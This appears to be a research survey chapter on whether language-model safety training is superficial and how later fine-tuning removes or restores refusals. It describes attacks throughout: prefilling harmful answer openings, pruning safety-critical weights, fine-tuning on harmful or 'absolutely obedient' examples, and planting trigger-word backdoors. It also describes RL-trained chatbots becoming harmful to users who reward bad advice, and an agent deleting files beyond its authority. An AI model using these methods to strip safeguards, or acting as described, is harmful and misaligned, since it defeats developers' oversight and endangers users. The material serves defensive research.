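Default behaviour is another difference, because refusal resembles the backdoor more than the repair. A compromised classifier gives correct answers unless the trigger is present, much as a safety-trained language model answers unless a request shows signs of harm. Results about purification therefore don't transfer automatically, and researchers have had to measure directly how much safety training changes a model and where in the model the changes occur.

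### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that the change is small goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment, the later training that turns it into an assistant, mainly teaches it a format for talking to users. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human raters judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

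Only 13 of the 1,000 *LIMA* examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues (not the Chen behind FRAG) later reported a much less favourable result for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The pretrained model gave harmful responses to 66% of the requests and a version tuned on the *LIMA* examples to 84%, so a model can evidently pick up an assistant's style without learning to refuse.

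Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the claim about abilities. Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of a set of school maths problems after fine-tuning on the *LIMA* examples, and 46.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 maths examples. GPT-4o, as judge, nevertheless preferred the *LIMA*-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 maths examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

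Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, narrowed the idea to safety. They propose that safety training teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, along with a few stock ways of refusing. This could be true even if the rest of alignment teaches the model a great deal, because a pretrained model may already represent much of what makes a request harmful.

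Part of the dispute comes from vague wording. The original hypothesis didn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", so supporters and critics could test different things. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to fix this by measuring the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights:

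$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}.$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score, $\theta$ the weights and $P_\theta$ a program with access to them. The program might contain a prompt, an adapter or a compressed set of training examples, and we can compare all three by measuring the program's length in bits. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but a very long one otherwise.

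No one can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the shortest programs they found. They studied maths, translation and instruction following, using models with 3 to 32 billion weights. On some of these tasks, a program of about 151 kilobytes gave strong performance. Getting the best performance from a pretrained model typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training reduced that by several orders of magnitude. These results are consistent with both earlier findings, that a little information can improve performance a lot and that more continues to help. The paper gives no length below which adaptation counts as superficial, so the hypothesis can now be measured, but only as a matter of degree.

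They didn't test safety, where the program's length would depend heavily on how one defines the task. If the model only has to avoid harmful output, the program can be extremely short, because starting every answer with a single phrase is nearly enough. If the model must also help with harmless requests, the program has to distinguish them from harmful ones and is presumably longer.

### The first few tokens

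In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model without safety tuning, and GPT-4 judged 68.6% of its answers harmful. When they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. For the pretrained Gemma-7B, an open-weight Google model that also had no safety tuning, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had presumably learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training could get a model through most tests by changing only how its answers begin.

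To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared each pretrained model with its safety-trained version one token at a time. They took a harmful request $x$ and a ready-made harmful answer $y$, gave both models the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

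where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and each $\pi$ is a model's probability for that token. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical.

Suppose the only possible first tokens are "I", which begins a refusal, and "Sure". If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the pretrained model gives 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 1.54. Later in the answer, the safety-trained model might give two candidates 0.55 and 0.45 while the pretrained model gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is then only 0.005.

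The real models showed this kind of pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the pretrained model would. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful output in 42.1% of cases, compared with almost none when it started the answer itself.

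One explanation for why safety training mainly affects an answer's first tokens is that people who write training examples don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses from the first word rarely produces a harmful opening, so there is little for training to penalise. This is another way the training signal can fade, and it is consistent with the 2026 proof that early gradients come mostly from an answer's first tokens.

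The divergence curve would be stronger evidence if it were compared with a curve for harmless requests. Text often becomes more predictable as it goes on, so the two models' predictions might converge somewhat anyway. Chen and colleagues, who studied alignment in general, also found the largest differences in roughly the first ten tokens. Some of the early difference may therefore come from learning to sound like an assistant. The experiment with supplied openings avoids this problem because it measures harmful output directly.

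#### Training on interrupted answers

The remedy that Qi and colleagues propose is to train on what they call safety recovery examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

where $r$ is the refusal and $h_{\le k}$ the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. The second term trains the model to keep its original answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$. They used 256 harmful examples and set $\alpha$ to 0.2. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

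The table gives attack success rates in percent on the same set of harmful requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised string of characters added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Varied settings for choosing tokens | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model stayed almost as useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%. But safety that reaches further into an answer isn't necessarily harder to train away. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the model's safeguards, although the attack success rate was lower than for the original model in several cases.

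In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning that mainly limited changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens of its response. After training on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. This is good evidence that changes to the opening tokens help cause the loss of safety, rather than only accompanying it. The defence suits companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, but anyone who has the weights can leave the penalty out.

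Shallow cues in a request also affect whether a safety-trained model complies. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests and cut phrases such as "create a list of", leaving only the harmful subject. Of 36 safety-trained models, 32 had a higher attack success rate with the phrase than without it. Cutting the phrase can leave a bare noun that doesn't ask for anything, which would exaggerate the effect, but Xiao and colleagues also found the effect in a controlled experiment with artificial styles. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) suggest a more general cause, which is that models are left to learn implicitly how to judge whether a request is harmful. They propose giving the model an explicit safety signal.

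### Safety-critical weights

Safety training might also be superficial in the sense that refusal depends on few weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such weights in two Llama-2 chat models. (This Wei is not the one who studied auxiliary data in backdoor purification.) They scored each weight by

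$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|\,\right],$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They calculated the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. Then they picked out weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised attack success to close to 100%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Random guessing would score about 37.5%, so a fall to 50% would be a substantial loss. Removing selected low-rank components reduced accuracy less. In one case, accuracy stayed at 58% while attack success rose to between 71% and 97%, depending on the attack.

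The 3% figure covers only the weights that the model needs for refusing but can mostly do without for ordinary answers, so it is not the share of the model that handles safety. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that ranked highest for refusals, including those that also mattered for ordinary answers, accuracy dropped to about 35%, or roughly chance. The weights that matter most for refusing are therefore largely ones the model needs for everything else. The test counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it contained nothing harmful.

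Freezing these weights during later fine-tuning protected safety only a little, less than it should have if safety resided in them. After fine-tuning on 50 ordinary examples, attacks succeeded 91% of the time with nothing frozen and 85% of the time with the top 67% of weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

Li and Kim's 2024 study found an even smaller set of units devoted to safety, about 1.3% to 1.4% of the model, and a larger benefit from freezing units during fine-tuning. However, its strongest setting also froze "complex" units, which serve both safety and ordinary tasks and make up about 70% of Llama-2. Refusal can apparently depend on a small part of the model even when freezing that part alone isn't enough to preserve it.

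### Putting refusals back from outside

Chen and colleagues measured how much of alignment a very shallow change can reproduce. A language model's last step multiplies its internal state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to score each possible next token. They froze the rest of the pretrained Llama-2 and trained only an addition to this matrix, so that the scores

$$(W + \Delta W)\,h$$

led to predictions like the chat model's. They call what this addition captures "superficial knowledge", because it can restyle the output but can't change how the earlier layers process the text. The table gives results in percent for the version with seven billion weights.

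| Test | Pretrained | With superficial knowledge | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths problems solved | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34 | 66 | 68 |

The shallow change reproduced all of the improvement on harmful requests but only about half of the improvement in maths. In the 13-billion-weight version, the model with the shallow change scored 55% on truthfulness, compared with 71% for the chat model. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is not merely superficial, although the part that concerns refusal may be largely superficial.

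They then fine-tuned the chat model on examples that teach it to present itself as completely obedient, which raised harmful responses from 0% to 96%. To restore safety, they attached a version of the extracted knowledge that takes the model's token scores as input and corrects them. Harmful responses fell to 8%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 46.6% to 45.6%. A method based on a carefully written prompt reduced harmful responses only to 93%.

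This correction is a practical way to restore refusals when the model's owner controls how it runs. It isn't a lasting repair that gives the model post-purification robustness, because the fine-tuned weights are unchanged and anyone who has them can remove the correction. The result also shows only that a shallow component is enough to produce refusals, and the original safety training may still have made deeper changes. Both the training and the test requests came from AdvBench, so the correction might work less well on other kinds of harm. "Shallow" refers to the component's position in the model, and a shallow component can still be large. The final matrix of Llama-2-7B holds about 131 million numbers.

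### Whether safety has a place of its own

If safety training added a separate component, it should change the weights in directions that other training doesn't use. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They calculated the change that alignment had made, $W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, and found the directions in which it was largest. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new change along those directions.

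Ponkshe and colleagues found that the alignment directions strengthened the effects of both harmful training and maths training, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful training. Their advantage over random directions was sometimes small. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, harmful fine-tuning raised Llama-3.2-1B from 2.80 to 4.07. With three-quarters of the directions kept, the score was 3.66 for the alignment directions and 3.56 for random ones. In another test, they fine-tuned on a mixture of maths and harmful answers, then removed the alignment directions from the resulting change. This reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy, so the removal did not selectively affect harm.

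They also compared the main directions of different changes directly, using the overlap

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top} Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions of two changes. It is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when they span the same space. The harmful change overlapped more with the maths change than with the alignment change. Part of the reason may be that the first two started from the same aligned model and used a similar training recipe. But when Ponkshe and colleagues did the safety tuning themselves, the safety change also overlapped more with the maths change than with the harmful one, which is harder to explain in this way.

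The models' internal activity gave a similar picture. Two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with maths prompts.

These findings contradict the 3% result less directly than they seem to. Wei and colleagues asked which weights are necessary for refusal, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked which directions large changes have in common. Training could change a model mostly along shared directions and still leave refusal dependent on a few particular weights. The overlap measure also ignores whether two changes along a direction have the same or opposite signs, and it can't detect nonlinear separation. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt defences that protect safety by blocking changes along a few directions in weight space.

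Most of these experiments also equate safety with refusing openly harmful requests, so finding where refusal happens wouldn't show that all of safety is an added filter. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes a related point about agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering. It distinguishes between completing the task, staying within the authority the user granted, and resisting hostile control. A score based on refusing or complying doesn't measure whether an agent stays within its authority. An agent might reliably refuse to help with a crime and still delete files it had no permission to touch. None of the studies above measures where in a model the restraint against such unauthorized actions comes from.

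Safety training may change a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who survey 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*, treat this idea as an unsettled hypothesis tied to particular models and interventions. Much of the detailed evidence comes from one model family, Llama-2. Wei and colleagues used only Llama-2 models, and they warn that models with different training data and methods might behave differently.

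## When later fine-tuning undoes a language model's safety training

A few training updates can remove nearly all of a language model's refusals, yet in some experiments most refusals remain after training on thousands of new examples. The outcome depends on the content and amount of the later data, the training method and the starting model. Researchers have proposed three general explanations, but each fits only part of the evidence.

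### What the later data contain

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on several small datasets. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst rating, before and after fine-tuning.

| Later training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
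|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3 → 50.0 | 1.8 → 88.8 |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3 → 80.0 | 1.8 → 91.8 |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0 → 72.1 | 0 → 87.3 |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 0.3 → 16.1 | 5.5 → 31.8 |
| Dolly, another such set | 0.6 → 12.1 | 4.5 → 23.9 |

Training Llama on the ten harmful examples took only five updates. The obedience examples contained nothing harmful, and neither OpenAI's filter nor GPT-4 flagged them. Training on Alpaca and Dolly weakened safety less, but it matters more for ordinary developers, who might use such data without intending to weaken it.

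Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two chat models from 2024, on 100 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate on the same benchmark rose from 6% to 75% for Llama and from 7% to 64% for Qwen.

A few examples in a harmless dataset may be weakening the model's safety training. To test this, Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. With one ranking method, attack success was 53% to 55% across three versions of Llama, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second method gave 62% to 71% and did worse than random selection for one version. Careful selection can therefore reduce the damage, but most of it remains.

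Fine-tuning undoes more of a model's safety training when the examples resemble harmful data. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measured harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 1.11 to 1.76, while 100 examples chosen for this resemblance raised it to 3.70.

Mixing refusals into the new fine-tuning data preserves some of the safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples, 91.8% of its answers received the worst safety rating. Adding 100 safety examples reduced this to 23.0%. When they fine-tuned it on the Alpaca dataset instead, adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did not reduce it further.

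Fine-tuning on a mixture of safe and harmful examples can also create a backdoor, which makes the model unsafe mainly when a request contains a trigger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 100 refusals and 100 harmful examples whose requests ended in three trigger words. The model gave answers rated most harmful to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it.

### How much data, and how the training is done

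Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA) and gave some models extra safety training beforehand. The table shows attack success rates in percent after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| with 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
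| with about 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| with 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| with about 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Full fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training mostly within the first 100 examples, while LoRA weakens it only slightly at first and more as the amount of data grows.

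Guo and colleagues used harsh settings for full fine-tuning, though. Their learning rate was two and a half times that of Qi and colleagues, their batches were much smaller, and they made five passes over the data instead of one. Qi and colleagues had used the officially recommended settings for Llama when fine-tuning on harmless data, and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse.

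The released Llama's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Few developers would deploy the model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* argues for reporting safety and capability together, and these results support that. General damage to the model can't fully explain the loss of safety, because Qwen lost less than five points on MMLU after 100 examples and its attack success rate still rose to 64%.

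LoRA's advantage is also hard to interpret because the LoRA runs used a different step size and batch size, and Guo and colleagues didn't report how well each method learned the Alpaca task. LoRA may have preserved safety partly by changing the model less overall.

Other comparisons suggest that LoRA's protection depends on the data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA tuning on harmless data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, attacks succeeded 94–96% of the time, and a LoRA variant designed to preserve safety lowered this only to 84–88%. In image generators, *SPQR* (2025) found that LoRA often preserved safety at least as well as full fine-tuning, and that higher-rank adapters eroded it more.

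### Which model

The same fine-tuning data can damage one model's safety much more than another's. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 100 school maths problems, its harmfulness score went from 1.11 to 1.38 with full fine-tuning and 1.10 with LoRA. Qwen3-1.7B went from 1.24 to 3.42 with full fine-tuning and 3.63 with LoRA. LoRA preserved Llama's safety but gave Qwen no protection. Llama's LoRA result also contradicts their statement that all the fine-tuning they tried increased harmfulness.

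The method of safety training seems to matter less, at least between the two that Guo and colleagues tried. They trained a Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) until its attack success rate was zero. Fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate to 67%, similar to the results for models trained on written refusals. Guo and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many commercial developers use.

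### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute reversion to the sheer quantity of pretraining data. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. They then ask what happens when a little new data joins a huge pretraining set and a much smaller alignment set. According to their theorem, the fit to each of the older sets worsens in roughly inverse proportion to its size:

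$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta K_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{align}}|\,\Delta K_{\text{align}},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta K$ is the increase in the divergence between the model's predictions and that data. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further, and they call the property elasticity.

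The theorem describes a model that fits all three datasets at once. In practice, training happens in sequence, and the fine-tuning loss usually excludes the pretraining text. Any return to earlier behaviour then has to come from what the weights still contain. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation.

Their experiments are more informative about relapse. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. Safety also fell faster in larger Qwen models (sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

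Another experiment gives weaker evidence of a pull towards pretraining. Ji and colleagues found it easier to train a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one than the reverse. This held in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). All of these checkpoints had already gone through some fine-tuning, and the later one had seen more data, which might lower its loss even without such a pull.

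*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the predicted pull as a restoring force that grows with distance from the pretrained state. More safety training should then lead to a faster relapse, but the results in the table above only partly fit this prediction. Models with 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than the released versions in seven of eight comparisons, while those with about 10,000 did so in only three. A small amount of extra safety training may therefore leave a model less safe after it is fine-tuned again, but the harm doesn't simply grow with the amount.

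### Curvature and the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues start from a different puzzle. If safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, training on maths problems should almost never move a model along them. They argue that training can begin in a safe direction and still curve into a dangerous one, under three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Safety depends strongly on a small set of directions and hardly at all on the rest.
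- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning steps are almost at right angles to those directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the model moves, the fine-tuning gradient turns towards them.

A network with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how this works. (The example is made up.) Suppose that safety depends only on $y$, with a safety loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, and that the fine-tuning loss is

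$$L = x + c\,x\,y.$$

At the starting point $(0,0)$, the gradient is $(1,0)$, so training changes only $x$. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $-t$. The gradient for $y$ is $c\,x$, which is now about $-ct$, so $y$ starts to grow and reaches roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}ct^2$. The safety loss is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}c\,t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}c^2t^4.$$

Drift grows with the square of training time, and the loss grows with the square of the drift, so training twice as long does 16 times as much damage.

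The general version replaces $c$ with $\gamma$, the strength of the coupling. If training already points partly along a sensitive direction, as it presumably does with harmful examples, the drift is proportional to $t$ and the loss to $t^2$. Damage then appears much sooner, which fits the difference between harmful and harmless data.

The law relies on strong simplifying assumptions. One is that the starting model already behaves exactly as its developers want, although Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions are enough. Another is that training is smooth, continuous gradient descent near the starting point, whereas real training takes finite steps on small batches, usually with a more complicated optimiser.

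The argument also has a gap. The general bound on safety loss has an error term proportional to the cube of the distance travelled. That distance grows in proportion to $t$, so early in training an error of order $t^3$ could outweigh a loss of order $t^4$. The fourth-power law requires this error to be negligible, as it is in the two-weight example, but the bound alone doesn't guarantee that.

Springer and colleagues confirm experimentally that sensitivity to safety data is concentrated in a few directions, as the first condition requires. They also compute an overlap score for how far each fine-tuning run moved the weights along those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones, but the 100 selected Alpaca examples were an exception, and with LoRA the pattern disappeared. The experiments don't measure the curvature coupling or check whether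 damage grows as $t^4$, so the law itself remains untested.

### Rebound and driving forces

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) track the probability $S$ that a model gives a safe answer. They split each change in $S$ into a driving force, which depends on the new training data, and a rebound force, which depends on how the model already answers.

The simplest case has one-token answers and assumes that training on one answer doesn't spill over to others. Let $a_i$ be the model's probability of giving answer $i$ when its answer is safe, $b_i$ the same when its answer is unsafe, and $p_i$ the share of answer $i$ in the new data. The change in $S$ is then proportional to

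$$S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound}}\Big].$$

The sum $\sum_i a_i^2$ measures how little the safe answers vary. It is 1 if the model always uses the same refusal and 0.1 if it uses ten refusals equally often. With $S = 0.95$ and very varied unsafe answers, the rebound force is about −0.95 in the first case and −0.095 in the second, so varied refusals should be harder to train away.

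This differs from elasticity because the formula doesn't involve the pretraining data. The rebound is part of the ordinary training gradient, which lowers the probability of the model's current answers while raising the probability of those in the new data. If the new data match the model's current answers exactly, the two effects cancel and the model doesn't change.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrowness by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers. The first set repeated a single refusal, the second used ten stock refusals, the third used answers written by a language model, and the fourth used those same answers rewritten in ten styles. Among models that started equally safe, those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, whether they were next trained on unsafe answers or ordinary Alpaca data. The model-written answers presumably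 also contained more information about each request, so narrowness may not be the only cause.

They also predicted that a model would learn safety faster if it had learned it before. They gave models safety training for different lengths of time, trained them on unsafe answers until their safety scores returned to the starting level, and then repeated the safety training. Models with a longer first round relearned safety faster, even though all the models began the last round with nearly the same score. They found the same effect with positive and negative film reviews, and with the kind of bad advice that causes emergent misalignment.

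Huang and colleagues also used these models to test elasticity. If a model returns to its pretrained state, it should lose its preference for the earlier safe answers. In one run with Gemma, the average log-probability per token of those answers was −1.376 before any safety training. Once safety had fallen back to its starting level, it was −1.152 for the model with the shortest first round and −1.041 for the one with the longest. Some of the increase might come from training on unsafe answers to the same requests. A model that skipped the first round would have been a useful control. Still, the trend suggests that some effect of safety training remains that the safety score doesn't measure.

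The full theory assumes that training on one text keeps having roughly the same effect on predictions for another, which is more plausible in short fine-tuning runs than in long ones. Huang and colleagues didn't measure the two forces directly. Of the three accounts, theirs has the best experimental support for its distinctive predictions, but this comes from a single study of models with at most eight billion weights.

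### Ten examples to restore refusals

The damage from harmless fine-tuning is easy to reverse. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, and that fine-tuning disrupts only the "routing" from recognition to refusal in the model's last layers.

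Several results support this conclusion less firmly than they seem to. Starting each answer with an apology lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most safety training. But the work on the first few tokens found that the same trick works on pretrained models with no safety training, so the drop doesn't show that safety training survived.

Guo and colleagues also copied the internal state after the last layer from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing over complying. That state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the preference no matter where in the model the damage had occurred.

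Their measure of "sharpness" has a similar problem. It is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^{\top},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. Sharpness fell by about two orders of magnitude after safety training. After 100 Alpaca examples, it rose 11-fold in part of the last layer. However, gradients on refusals shrink as a model becomes more confident in refusing, so lower confidence could raise the sharpness by itself. This wouldn't explain why the sharpness rose in the last layers while it kept falling in the middle ones, so the location may still be informative.

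Better evidence comes from reading the model's preferred next token at each layer. In the damaged model, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew more.

The ten-example result also lacks a control model that never had safety training. Such a model might learn to refuse from ten examples too, since refusing is simple. Huang and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this, because it shows that models with longer earlier training relearned faster from matched starting scores. Guo and colleagues also didn't report whether the restored models wrongly refused harmless requests.

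A few updates can make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests, and a few more can make it refuse them again. A developer who controls the model can therefore add a short round of safety tuning after each fine-tuning run, which takes little compute. But this may only return the model to its earlier state, when fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo its safety training. Guo and colleagues didn't fine-tune the restored models again, so it is unclear whether the second round of safety tuning is any more durable than the first.

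### When safety held

Random changes to the weights do surprisingly little damage. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved four open-weight models in random directions and found that each stayed safe within some distance of its starting point. They call this region the safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) defines it as the set of changes for which

$$\text{ASR}(\theta + \alpha\,\hat d_1 + \beta\,\hat d_2) \le \text{threshold}, \qquad |\alpha| \le \epsilon_1,\; |\beta| \le \epsilon_2,$$

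where ASR is the attack success rate and $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$ are random directions.

A model can have a wide safety basin and still relapse easily. Springer and colleagues prove that if safety depends on $d$ directions out of $n$, a random change to the weights has only about $d/n$ of its squared length along them. With 1,000 sensitive directions and seven billion weights, that is one part in seven million. Fine-tuning isn't random, so it can find those directions quickly. A wide basin is therefore evidence that safety can withstand noise, such as small rounding errors in the weights, but it is little guide to the effect of further training. Peng and colleagues' finding that larger models have wider basins is compatible with Ji and colleagues' finding that larger models relapse faster.

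In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, to please simulated users. Half the users rewarded short-sighted answers, such as encouragement to start smoking. The researchers measured how much more harmful the models' answers were for these users than for the others.

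In an environment where the chatbot acted as a therapist, larger models became less harmful than smaller ones (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). To learn why, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two pretrained models with about seven billion weights in the same way. These models became roughly as harmful as the smallest chat models, while their chat versions showed little or no harm of this kind. The protection therefore came from the chat models' later training, not their size, though that training also taught them to follow instructions.

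The likely reason is that this kind of reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already produces. Each run generated 3,000 answers, half of them for the users who rewarded harm. If a model gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, only one or two would appear in the run, which leaves little to reinforce. Fine-tuning on written examples doesn't have this limit, because the harmful answers come from outside the model.

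The protection didn't extend to the other two environments, where larger models became more harmful (correlations of +0.81 for general advice and +0.72 for political questions). In the advice environment, telling the chatbot that it was a therapist broke this pattern. Even in the therapy environment, one model with four billion weights became no more harmful for half the run, then sharply more harmful, which its initial answers didn't predict. Rewarding harm more directly can also remove the protection. *HarmRLVR* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with harmful rewards flattened a model's safety basin almost entirely, and more than fine-tuning on harmful examples did.

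### Conditions that favour lasting safety

The best-supported condition for safety training to last is that the later data contains no harmful examples. Qi and colleagues and Springer and colleagues both found that explicitly harmful data did more damage than ordinary data, across four models and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. But harmless data alone doesn't guarantee that safety training lasts, and a filter for harmful text can miss examples that teach obedience.

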